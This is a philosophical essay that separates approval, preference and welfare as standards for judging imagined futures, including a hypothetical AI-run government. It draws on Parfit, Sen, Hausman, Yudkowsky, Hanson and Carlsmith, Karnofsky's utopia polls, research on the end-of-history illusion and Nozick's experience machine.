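# Approval, preference and welfare in judging an imagined future

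## How approval, preference and welfare differ

Approval, preference and welfare are three standards for judging a state of affairs by reference to the people who live in it. Someone approves of a state of affairs when she finds it acceptable, and prefers it to another when she ranks it higher. It serves her welfare, or well-being, to the extent that her life goes well for her in it. In ordinary life the three mostly coincide, so people rarely need to distinguish them. For example, a person who takes a job she wanted will usually find it acceptable and be better off for having it.

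People who argue about the long run, and more recently about whether AI systems should govern, often claim that people alive today would find some future acceptable. This can mean that people today would approve of it, answering yes if someone described it and asked. It can also mean that they would prefer it to the alternatives, or that they would be well off in it, whatever they say about it now. "Acceptable" fits all three meanings well enough that a speaker can collect evidence for one and draw a conclusion about another without noticing. A survey in which most people say yes is evidence of approval. Concluding that they would prefer that future takes a further premise, and concluding that they would be well off in it takes several.

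### Ranking options and drawing a line

A preference ranks one option above another, so it requires at least two options. When a person approves of something, she judges a single option against a standard. The standard might be a moral minimum, her present circumstances, or what she thinks she has a right to expect. If the standard changes, she may no longer approve of the same option.

Voting theorists have defined the difference between approval and preference precisely, because a ballot can collect either. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, model a voter who ranks all the candidates from best to worst and then draws a bar in the ranking. She approves of the candidates to the left of the bar and disapproves of those to the right. A voter whose ballot reads *a b | c d* likes *a* best and *d* least, and finds only *a* and *b* acceptable. To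 be consistent, a voter must rank every candidate she approves of above every candidate she disapproves of. She can put the bar anywhere, including after the last name if she approves of everyone, or before the first if she approves of no one.

A person can rationally prefer one future to every feasible alternative and still disapprove of it. Similarly, a voter who finds every candidate unacceptable still has a favourite, whom she would choose every time.

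A group's preferences can also differ from its approvals. In the smallest of Brams and Sanver's examples, three voters cast the ballots *a b | c*, *b | a c* and *c | a b*, where each voter ranks the candidates from left to right and approves of those before the bar. Two of the three rank *a* above *b*, and two rank *a* above *c*, so *a* wins every head-to-head vote. But only one voter approves of *a*, while two approve of *b*. An organiser could accurately report majority support for *a* if she put the candidates to these voters in pairs, or that most of them reject *a* if she asked which candidates they could accept.

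Brams and Sanver concluded in 2006 that approval information can't be derived from preference information, or the reverse. In the version published as a book chapter, *Voting Systems that Combine Approval and Preference* (2009), they wrote that one can't *necessarily* be derived from the other. The softer wording is better because the consistency rule allows some inferences. If a voter approves of *a* but not *b*, the voter prefers *a* to *b*. But even a complete ranking doesn't show where the voter's bar for approval lies.

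### Ana and three futures

Suppose Ana is considering three ways the next fifty years might go. In the human-run future, people keep governing themselves and end extreme poverty. In the AI-run future, an AI system governs, also ends extreme poverty, and makes much faster progress in medicine. In the status quo, people govern and extreme poverty persists.

Ana considers a world acceptable only if nobody is destitute and people make the large decisions. Only the human-run future meets both conditions, so it is the only one she approves of. She prefers the AI-run future to the status quo because ending poverty matters more to her than keeping human control. She also has a painful chronic illness, which the AI-run future would cure and the human-run future would only relieve. She would therefore be best off in the AI-run future and worst off under the status quo.

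| | Human-run future | AI-run future | Status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ranking | first | second | third |
| Ana's approval | yes | no | no |
| Ana's welfare | middling | highest | lowest |

Ana would approve of the human-run future but not the AI-run one. She would still prefer the AI-run future to the status quo, though she would prefer the human-run future to both. The AI-run future is the best of the three for welfare. The status quo fails by all three standards.

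A small change in the available options or in a definition can change what someone could truthfully report about Ana, even if her views stay the same. Suppose the human-run future turns out to be unattainable. The AI-run future is now her highest-ranked feasible option, so a campaigner could announce that Ana prefers AI government to every available alternative, although she still disapproves of it. Or suppose a pollster defines "acceptable" as "better than today". Her answer about the AI-run future changes to yes, because the pollster has replaced her own standard with a comparison to the status quo.

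### Words and choices

Preferences can't be observed directly, so they are usually identified in one of two ways. A stated preference is one that a person reports, as in a survey. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, notes that economists normally treat choices as revealed preferences, given some assumptions. Some of these assumptions are about the person's beliefs. A diner who would rather have the fish may order the chicken because she wrongly thinks the fish has run out, and a waiter unaware of her mistake will infer that she prefers the chicken. Stated preferences avoid this problem, but people also give confident answers to questions they have barely considered.

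Nobody chooses between two complete futures, so there is little behaviour to infer anything from, and most of the evidence has to come from what people say.

Whichever method an observer uses, she learns about a preference in the economist's wide sense, which covers everything that matters to the person and not only self-interest. A man can prefer that a remote forest survive while knowing that he will never visit it and that its loss would not harm him. An observer can learn something about his values from this preference, but not how well his life is going. To judge that, she needs some view of what a good life is.

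### What welfare consists in

The standard classification of theories of welfare comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he divided them into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. Later writers have mostly kept this classification. For example, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) uses nearly the same three categories, with preferences in place of desires.

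On a hedonistic theory, the best life for a person is the one in which she is happiest. Parfit thought the usual picture of pleasure was too simple, because the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem and reading a tragedy share no single feeling. Their common feature is that the person wants each of them while she is having it. He called the resulting view Preference-Hedonism. His extreme case is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than drift in confused euphoria. A Preference-Hedonist can accept that Freud's life went better that way. But on this view, only wants about one's own conscious experience matter.

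On a desire-fulfilment theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she desires. A desire is fulfilled when the desired thing happens, even if the person never learns of it or feels fulfilled. Parfit used deception to show how this view differs from Preference-Hedonism. A man might strongly want other people not to deceive him, yet live among people who deceive him so well that he never finds out. A Preference-Hedonist would say that nothing bad has happened to him, since his experience is the same as it would have been among honest friends, but a desire theorist can hold that his life has gone worse.

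On an objective list theory, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's candidates for the good things include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and an awareness of true beauty, and his candidates for the bad include betrayal, manipulation, and the loss of liberty or dignity. Objective list theorists and desire theorists agree about many cases but explain them differently. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for someone because he does not want it, whereas an objective list theorist thinks he does not want it because it is bad for him.

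Parfit described a case where the verdicts differ. He borrowed an example from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a man wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Parfit added that the man knows he could instead make great progress in some useful part of applied mathematics. If the man's informed preferences determine what is good for him, counting grass could be the best life for him. Many people find that hard to believe, and an objective list theorist can reject it.

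The last row of Ana's table therefore depends on a theory of welfare. A hedonist will probably say that the end of her pain settles the question, and that her disapproval of AI government matters only to the extent that it makes her life less pleasant. An objective list theorist has to weigh the cure against whatever liberty or dignity Ana loses, and so would want to know how the AI system treats the people it governs. A desire theorist's answer depends on which of Ana's desires are counted.

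### Which desires count

The simplest desire theory counts all of a person's desires. Parfit called it the Unrestricted Theory and rejected it because of one case. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. On the Unrestricted Theory, the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit found this implausible, and most readers have agreed.

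His replacement, the Success Theory, counts only a person's desires about her own life. He tested this limit with an exile who has lost all contact with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, that is terrible, but under this theory it does not make the exile's life go worse, because his wish that his children flourish is about them. Suppose instead that the children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them. Being a successful parent was one of the things he most wanted from his own life, so under this theory his failure makes his life worse, even though he never learns of it.

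The exile might try to get around this by saying that he wants to *be someone whose children do well*, which sounds like a desire about himself. Parfit answered that this desire is about him in name only, much as a shaving cut in the twentieth century "changes" Confucius only by making it true that someone later cut a cheek on the planet where he had lived.

Ana's wish that people should govern is about how the world should go, so it looks more like the exile's wish for his children than his wish to be a good parent. But if she wants to take part in governing, with a vote that matters, her wish is partly about her own life and a Success Theorist should count it. These two kinds of wish are harder to separate here than they were with the stranger, because Ana has to live in whatever world results. Parfit allowed that it may be unclear what his restriction excludes.

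The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar conclusion by studying motives. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) attacked economists' habit of treating choices, preferences and interests as one thing. His argument, as Peter and Schmid (2005) summarise it in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, depends on separating narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's suffering makes her feel worse and she acts to relieve it. This is in a sense egoistic, because her own welfare depends on that of the person she helps. She acts from commitment when the suffering doesn't affect her own welfare, but she thinks it wrong and is ready to do something about it. A person acting from commitment may therefore knowingly choose what is worse for her.

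In a 2019 paper on Sen's essay and its interpreters, Peacock adds a useful correction. The two differ in the person's reason for choosing. The welfare she expects from the choice does not settle which one it is, because someone can act on principle and also happen to profit.

Ana ranks the human-run future first out of commitment to self-government, which she puts ahead of the cure even though she knows about it. If a desire theorist counts that desire in full, and it is her strongest, then the human-run future is the best one *for Ana*, and giving up the cure is no loss to her on balance. By the same reasoning, nobody who gets what she most wants could ever sacrifice her own good, however much she suffers for it. That seems plainly false of people who knowingly take on harm for others. Fumagalli, who defends a preference theory, lists such cases among the contested ones and thinks that other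 defenders may reasonably take different positions on them. The cases at least give a desire theorist a strong reason to leave some desires out.

Restricting the theory to self-regarding desires does not fully fix it. Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, but that leaves her with an overwhelming desire for another dose every morning for the rest of her life. She has an ample supply and can always fulfil the desire at once. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, the injection greatly increases her welfare, yet almost anyone would refuse it and would regret having had it.

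Ignoring desires that the person would rather not have doesn't fix the problem, because people in agony would rather not have their desire for the agony to stop, and that desire surely counts. Parfit appealed instead to what he called global preferences, which are about a whole life or a whole stretch of one. The addict's global preference is to be free of the drug, and she formed it taking the morning cravings into account.

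### Three roles for approval

Even with a theory of welfare in hand, there are several different reasons why someone might care whether people approve of a future.

Approval may *constitute* welfare, or be part of what constitutes it. Desire theorists hold this view, at least about preferences. They think that when the preferred thing happens, the person is to that extent better off, and that the preference is not a sign of some further good. Parfit ended his appendix with a composite view, on which it is good for someone to have such things as knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. Either part alone would have little or no value. Both views give advance approval less weight than they might seem to. On a desire theory, approving of a future today benefits someone only if that future arrives and the desire was of a kind that counts. On the composite view, the person must want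 these things while living that future life.

Approval may instead be *evidence* of welfare. People know a good deal about themselves, so if they say a life would suit them, that is some reason to think it would, though this evidence can be misleading.

Approval may also *confer authority*, whatever the effect on welfare. A competent adult can refuse an operation that would help her, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her even if she recovers. In politics, Hersch mentions the view that a democratic government ought to enact the will of the people, and points out that if this were the only aim of policy, nobody would need an account linking preferences to welfare. Approval in this role bears on legitimacy, the right of a person or institution to decide for others, which is separate from how good the decisions are. If Ana objects to AI government because nobody asked her, showing her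 that she would be healthier under it does not answer her objection.

### When preferences are evidence

The evidential role of preferences has received the most careful treatment, largely because economists rely on it. Cost-benefit analysts measure welfare by how far people's preferences are satisfied, and infer those preferences from what people would pay. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) agree with critics that welfare cannot simply be preference satisfaction, since people's preferences are not always self-interested and false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. They still defend the practice, arguing that it only requires preferences to be evidence of welfare. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them, whichever theory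 of welfare is true.

Hersch sets out the view, as the philosopher Daniel Hausman later developed it, in three conditions: the person has true beliefs about the feasible alternatives, she is a competent judge of what is good for her, and her choice aims at her own good. Suppose she is offered a drink that contains arsenic. If all three conditions hold, she will refuse it, and her refusal is evidence that the drink is bad for her. But she may drink it because she does not know what arsenic is, or because she is so low that she misjudges whether death would be good for her. Or she may drink it knowing exactly what it will do, because nothing else will convince the authorities that the water supply of millions is poisoned. Her choice does not show that the drink is good for her in any of these cases. Hersch also gives a milder example of a choice with another aim, in which a slightly hungry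 person gives her sandwich to a famished stranger. This is very close to what Sen meant by commitment.

It is unclear how anyone could check the conditions. An economist seems to need a standard of welfare to say that someone is a good judge of her own welfare, and the view was attractive because it avoided needing one. Hausman answers that platitudes are enough, since one can say that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse without a philosophical theory. Hersch replies that where a platitude settles the case, nobody needs to consult people's choices. He suggests a charitable reading, on which economists use the platitudes to find out in what kinds of situation people choose well, and then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies.

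His main complaint still applies on that reading. Platitudes can support other measures, such as life satisfaction surveys or life expectancy, in the same way. When those measures and people's preferences support different policies, the evidential view gives no reason to side with the preferences.

Other critics question how reliable preferences are as evidence of welfare. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are good enough evidence, or the best available. Fumagalli, who holds that informed preferences constitute welfare, thinks the evidential account applies only narrowly, and quotes Hausman's concession that its conditions, taken together, "are often not met". Hausman (2022), in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, accepts that the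 findings of behavioural economics undermine the old policy of deferring to whatever people prefer. Some economists have responded by looking for people's "true" preferences beneath the ones they display. The economist Robert Sugden rejects that search and wants economists to look at people's opportunities instead.

These objections do not defeat the evidential view for everyday choices, where its conditions often hold, but they are much stronger for judgements about whole futures. Nobody has detailed true beliefs about what life would be like under an arrangement that has never existed. People are decent judges of lunch because they have eaten many lunches, but they have no comparable experience of future forms of government. The condition about aims is arguably the least likely to hold, because someone who is asked how the world should be run will tend to answer as a citizen, with other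 people's interests and her own principles in view, as Ana does. Her rejection of the AI-run future is excellent evidence of what she believes about self-government, but it is close to worthless as evidence of how well she would live there, and by the terms of the example it points the wrong way.

### What to ask about any such claim

A claim that people would accept some future can be unclear in several ways, including whose approval it concerns. It could concern people alive now or people who will live in that future, who may not be the same people. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, will usually mean people who already exist. The claim could also concern an idealised judgement, the one someone would make if she were fully informed and reasoned well.

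Approval also differs in when people give it. A prior judgement of a future comes from someone who has not lived in it, and a later judgement comes from someone who is living in it or has done so. Endorsement, which is approval that a person stands by after thinking it over, can occur at either time.

Later judgements benefit from experience, but they can reflect adaptive preferences, which have adjusted to what is available. Parfit showed that later judgements can mislead even without such adjustment. He supposes that he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party and never regrets it, but that he would never have regretted going to the party either. If not regretting a choice proved that it was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. Parfit's solution was to compare how glad he would have been in each case, so a judgement made after living through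 only one of the options is never enough.

It also matters what people are approving of. They can approve of one feature of a future, such as its medicine, but reject the future as a whole. They can also judge the future for themselves or for everyone. Either judgement relies on some standard or list of alternatives, which the person reporting it may not mention.

The last distinction is whether someone appeals to the approval as evidence of welfare or as permission. Better evidence can correct it as evidence of welfare, and a doctor who knows more about Ana's illness than she does may know more about where she would be well off. But when the approval is meant as permission and Ana says no, the doctor's knowledge is not a substitute for her consent.

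## People of the past judging the present

One way to find out what a prior judgement of the future is worth is to imagine someone from the past judging today's world, since we can't ask people of the future how their lives are going. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines Benjamin Franklin arriving in the early 21st century with no time to adjust. Franklin was clever and forward-looking, so he would probably agree that life has improved since the 18th century. Yudkowsky thinks he would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened", and that anyone who doubts this overestimates how normal their own time is.

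He then applies the case to people today. If the future goes well, something about it would shock us too. He claims that a eutopia, his word for a really good future, would make us uncomfortable *because* it is better. He isn't claiming that every apparent utopia hides a dark flaw, or that good ends require evil means.

Step by step, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Franklin would recoil from much of the present.
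2. The present is still better for the people living in it than the 18th century was for the people living then.
3. So an ancestor can recoil from a future that is good for its inhabitants.
4. People today stand to the far future roughly as Franklin stands to us.
5. So if people today recoil from a description of the far future, that is only weak evidence that its inhabitants would be badly off.

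Step 3 needs only one good example, but step 5 depends on how often people recoil from good futures. Suppose people recoil from every bad far future and from nine in ten good ones. If a given future starts with an even chance of being good, their recoil lowers that chance only to about 47%. If they recoil from just one in ten good futures, it lowers the chance to 9%. The Franklin case gives some reason to think the higher rate is closer to the truth when the changes are very large, but one imagined visitor can't establish a rate.

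Yudkowsky cautions that most possible changes make things worse, and that only a few discomforts come from things getting better. A strange future picked at random is therefore probably bad, however people feel about it. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs.

Disgust also differs from disapproval. Franklin, as Yudkowsky describes him, agrees that life has improved, so he may well prefer the 21st century to his own and even find it acceptable on balance. For the case to show that approval can diverge from welfare, he must still disapprove after he has calmed down and thought about it. His considered view would depend on what he is reacting to.

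### Missing facts, different values, real losses

Some of Franklin's disgust might come from ignorance. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis on the people who executed witches in England three hundred years earlier. They believed that witches had sold themselves to the devil in return for powers they used to kill their neighbours. Lewis thought that anyone who really believed this would want the witches punished, so the later change was in factual belief, not moral principle. Similarly, Franklin might be appalled to see surgeons cutting the hearts out of dead people, until someone explained that the hearts keep other patients alive. His earlier horror would then be no evidence against transplants.

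No amount of explanation would change other reactions. Yudkowsky mentions that setting a cat on fire was a popular entertainment in the 16th century. The spectators' enjoyment didn't depend on ignorance about cats. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) notes that many past societies would be aghast at the modern loss of honour, bonds of loyalty and warrior virtues. Many people also thought the dominance of their own religion or empire mattered most. A visitor with those values could understand today's world perfectly and still condemn it.

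Franklin could also be right to object to some of what he saw. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and think this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. If Franklin walked into a factory farm and felt sick, he would be noticing something that most people today avoid looking at, and it would be a mistake to put his disgust down to unfamiliarity alone. This doesn't affect Step 2, which is only about people.

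Gwern describes losses that are harder to assess. People often describe moral progress as the extension of concern from family to nation, then to all humanity, and then to animals, but Gwern argues that people have also withdrawn concern from gods, sacred places and graves, among other things. The ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state and honoured the gods' wishes and possessions. A modern reader will say that nobody lost anything when this stopped, since the gods never existed, which makes it another disagreement about facts. That reply doesn't work for graves, because a Greek who found a motorway running over his family's tombs would have his facts right, and telling him that drivers benefit would not address his complaint.

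### A healthy world with nothing the visitor values

The Greek's complaint can also apply to a whole society. A European nobleman of about 1500 might be delighted to hear that his descendants will have hot water, live to eighty and rarely die by violence. But he would also learn that almost nobody will share his faith, that hereditary rank will count for little, and that people will find his idea of honour ridiculous. He could accept every claim about health and comfort and still say that what he cared about will have died out, and that these contented people might as well be strangers to him.

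According to this objection, a future can be good for its people without being something their ancestors should approve of. But if someone asks the nobleman only whether his descendants are well off, the disappearance of his values is a reason to say no only if those values are part of what makes a life good. On an objective list theory, they could be. He might include piety on the list, in which case he and his descendants would disagree about what welfare is.

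The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people today should expect to be in the nobleman's position, with or without AI. Human cultures are very malleable, and they have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, which he expects to speed up greatly over the next century or so. He therefore expects our descendants to soon have values quite unlike ours, even if they are all biological humans. If so, fear of AI is mostly fear of any future with different values, directed at one kind of descendant. Hanson gives present approval very little weight. He suspects that if people in the past had understood what changes were coming, most would have voted against most of them, and he credits part of past progress to their ignorance.

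In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's case as a charge of partiality. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group. He argues that AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect, because people will design them to fit human social roles and because legal and social incentives will constrain them. He also thinks the worriers underestimate how much future humans will differ from us.

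Carlsmith thinks the claim about AIs is under-argued, because an AI could fit into the human economy without having human-like values, and laws that protect people may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power. He takes the claim about future humans more seriously, but thinks it supports a different conclusion. If values would drift until the future was worthless from our point of view, and we care about the future having value, we have a reason to exert *more* control over it.

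Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith objects that almost any creature is glad it didn't end up with different values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad we hadn't interfered too. What matters is whether the *Greeks* would be glad, on reflection, that they had left our values alone. A traditional view is that they would. Someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong and persuade him, so if he had somehow prevented its abolition, he would have made a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't easily accept this view, since he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after full reflection, their example gives us little reason to relax about our own descendants.

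Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection. He remains uncomfortable with trying to control what future people care about, and he doesn't conclude that people should fix the values of the future in place. He also suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection.

His argument gives little weight to people's first reactions and much more to what they would think once they fully understood the future. It also limits what later judgements can show, because the later inhabitants are almost certain to be satisfied with their own values. The claim that the present is better than Franklin's century is therefore better supported by things Franklin would also value, such as more children surviving to adulthood, than by our preference for our own morals.

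### Why described utopias repel

People are also unenthusiastic about futures designed to please them. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky reports asking several hundred people to rate visions of utopia, some taken from existing writing and some his own. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. The highest-rated was a world where people can do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with anyone else, and can afford whatever they want. This surprised Karnofsky, because most of his respondents identified with the political left. A utopia centred on government was rated very poorly.

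In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that respondents were lukewarm about every complete utopia he described but rated single features much higher. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scored 4.5 or higher. This was an informal online poll, which he concedes was a bit goofy, and the exact scores probably depend a lot on his wording.

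Karnofsky argues that utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, humour and friendship from difficulty and conflict, which utopias remove. They sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life in any detail has to describe a particular way of living, which most readers would not choose. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so any invented world seems to have something missing. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a community whose members work four hours a day at tasks they choose and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and chess. He thinks nearly every sentence in a summary of the book describes an improvement for most people, yet when he pictures the community he sees fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain. He adds that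 today's world could easily sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived 1,000 years ago.

If he is right, a low rating for a described future is partly a rating of the description. The reader may still be right about the place. Someone who suspects that the members of *Walden Two* aren't free may have understood it well, but the poll can't distinguish that reader from one who only finds the summary thin.

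To show that a satisfying utopia might still exist, Karnofsky lays out a range from conservative to radical:

| Utopia | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Most conservative | Cancer disappears, and perhaps hunger, violence and racism too | Everything else about today's world |
| Fairly conservative | Everyone is healthy and comfortable for life, and people make and enjoy far more ambitious art, games and science | Careers, romance, competition, jealousy, failure |
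| Fairly radical | The same, and nearly everyone has much greater emotional calm | Most careers and pastimes, with much less suffering over failure |
| Most radical | Everyone is in a state of maximum happiness at all times | Nothing in particular |

Almost nobody objects to the first, but it isn't inspiring. Many people regard the last as a dystopia. Karnofsky expects each reader to find some tolerable point in between, but he prefers a fifth option to any of the four, in which everyone starts in a waiting room with a door to each world and can arrange to come back later and choose again. Status quo bias, a tendency to favour whatever one already has, may explain part of the appeal of the conservative end.

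### Approved futures that fall short

The Franklin case is about good futures that people might reject. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the reverse. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Most people would presumably approve of this world, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it might have only a small fraction of the value of the best futures humanity could reach.

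They measure value with gambles. If a 50–50 gamble between a near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the common-sense utopia for certain, then the near-best future is more than twice as good as the common-sense utopia.

A society could fall short by being too small. If more happy lives make the world better, a civilisation confined to one solar system could have billions of times less value than one that fills a galaxy, and its inhabitants might never notice anything wrong. A society could also leave digital beings, who could vastly outnumber humans, much worse off than they could have been. Or it could act on the wrong theory of welfare. It might fill the world with beings in constant bliss who have no autonomy, friendship or knowledge, which an objective list theorist would call a disaster, or with striving and achievement, which a hedonist could regard as an enormous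 waste of resources.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of a future as the product of many such factors, so moderate shortfalls in several of them can together cause a large loss. For example, a future that scored 80% on each of five factors would have about 33% (0.8⁵) of the possible value, even though no single factor would look catastrophic.

They admit that the conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They distinguish hoping for such a gamble from being right to choose it, but some readers will take the implication as a reason to reject their measure of value. The argument also depends on whose good counts. Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that a small, happy civilisation is no worse for anyone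 in it than a vast one, since the people who would have filled the galaxy never exist. That reply doesn't cover digital beings who exist and are treated badly. So the argument is stronger against using approval as evidence that a future is the best available than against using it as evidence that the people who approve would be well off.

### Underestimating one's own change

Karnofsky thinks people are entitled to resist radical futures because they haven't been through the steps that lead to them. Many things about today's world would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but a person who lived through all 300 years one step at a time would have changed along the way and might feel all right about it. Yudkowsky noticed something similar when he invented a fictional world out of arguably good ideas that offended him, such as a taboo on discussing science in public. After a while he began to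 wonder whether getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people can't foresee how they will change, which makes it harder for them to allow for that change when judging a future. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and found that at every age people thought they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change relatively little in the next.

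For the largest study, the researchers recruited 7,519 adults, 80% of them women, through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Everyone completed a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then asked a random half to complete it as they would have ten years earlier, and the other half as they expected to in ten years. They compared the changes that people of a given age predicted with the changes that people ten years older recalled, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life. The predicted changes were smaller. They were also smaller among 2,717 people who rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success, and among 7,130 who answered questions about their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday.

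A last study, of 170 people, measured the effect in dollars. Some participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier perform in the coming week.

People may exaggerate how much they have changed, so Quoidbach and his co-authors looked at a separate American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On an index where a higher number means less change, actual change in that survey was 0.52. In their own sample, recalled change was 0.51 and predicted change was 0.65, which suggests that the errors were mainly in the predictions. But Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the two samples had answered different questionnaires. He also thought the concert comparison was unfair,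 because people know what became of their old favourite band and may have disliked its later albums.

Jarrett also raised the deeper problem that someone may expect to become either more or less outgoing without knowing which, and then her best single prediction is her present score. Berreby reported a related point from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg about the questions on preferences. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing in ten years. She should answer "the same" to every question, even though she should also expect two of her favourites to change. Her predictions will show less change than older people recall, even though she has made no mistake. The researchers had partly anticipated this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap between predicted and recalled change appeared there too.

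People may also expect to stay the same partly because they know something about how personality develops. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past decade but didn't expect to become more so. For openness, at least, this fits other research, which found that it tends to rise until adolescence and then level off.

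A better test follows the same people over time. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, did this with 2,390 American adults who rated their lives from 0 to 10 in three surveys, each about nine years apart. Average satisfaction barely changed, but younger and middle-aged people expected their lives to get better and older people expected theirs to get worse. In predicting how much their satisfaction would change, 37.7% of participants were accurate, 26.4% expected too much change and 35.9% too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people are either accurate or expect too much change. That is true of these figures, but among the people who were wrong, more expected too little change than too much.

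Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, re-analysed the data and argued that they supported their own view. A stable average can hide a lot of individual movement, they argued, just as the average height of a skyscraper's lifts can stay the same while each lift goes up and down. They compared the size of each person's predicted and actual change, ignoring direction, and found that people slightly underestimated how much their satisfaction would change. Busseri and Harris (2020) restated their original finding in reply. The re-analysis is right about individual movement, but Jarrett's problem still applies. If people can't tell whether their lives will get better or worse, a sensible prediction will be close to no change, and the actual changes will look larger.

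More recent evidence supports part of the original claim. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime, and compared the answers with long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. The respondents thought personality changed less than almost anything else they rated, but in the surveys it changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. However, this misconception seemed limited to personality, and the respondents were estimating population averages, not their own futures.

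A person's values matter more than her personality or her favourite band when she judges a future society, but the evidence that people underestimate how much they will change is weakest for values. The 2013 study of values relied on people's memories, which nobody checked against ratings the same people had given ten years before. People may plausibly underestimate how much their values will change, but these studies don't establish it. If people do underestimate it, someone who rejects a future because she would hate living there may be wrong about how she would feel after thirty years of it. Her objection to that future on principle would be unaffected, because it isn't a prediction about her feelings.

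## The experience machine and the pull of the familiar

In philosophy's best-known example of refusing an imagined life, the person deciding knows that she would enjoy it, so her refusal doesn't depend on a prediction about her feelings. In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks her experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and comes out for a few minutes or hours in between to pick the next ones. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick asked his readers whether they would plug in for life, and expected them to refuse.

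Nozick suggested several reasons for refusing to use the machine. People want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought that someone who had spent years in the tank would be neither brave nor kind nor witty, just "an indeterminate blob". And the machine would confine them to a world that other people had made up. He then imagined more machines to fill these gaps. A transformation machine would give someone whatever character she liked, and a result machine would bring about anything in the world that she could have brought about herself. He was most disturbed that all these machines would live people's lives for them.

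### From refusing to being worse off

Nozick concluded that something besides experience *matters to us*. In the 1974 passage, he was leading up to a point about how people may treat animals and didn't offer a theory of welfare. Later philosophers used the passage as a refutation of hedonism. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) lists more than two dozen authors who treat it as a knockdown argument.

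To reach that conclusion, they have to infer from the refusal that people would prefer a real life even to a more enjoyable simulated one. But someone might refuse because she doubts that the machine would work, because she has small children, or because she would rather not make such a large change. They also have to infer from the preference that the machine would be bad for her. That doesn't necessarily follow either, since people sometimes prefer what is worse for them, as Sen pointed out about commitment.

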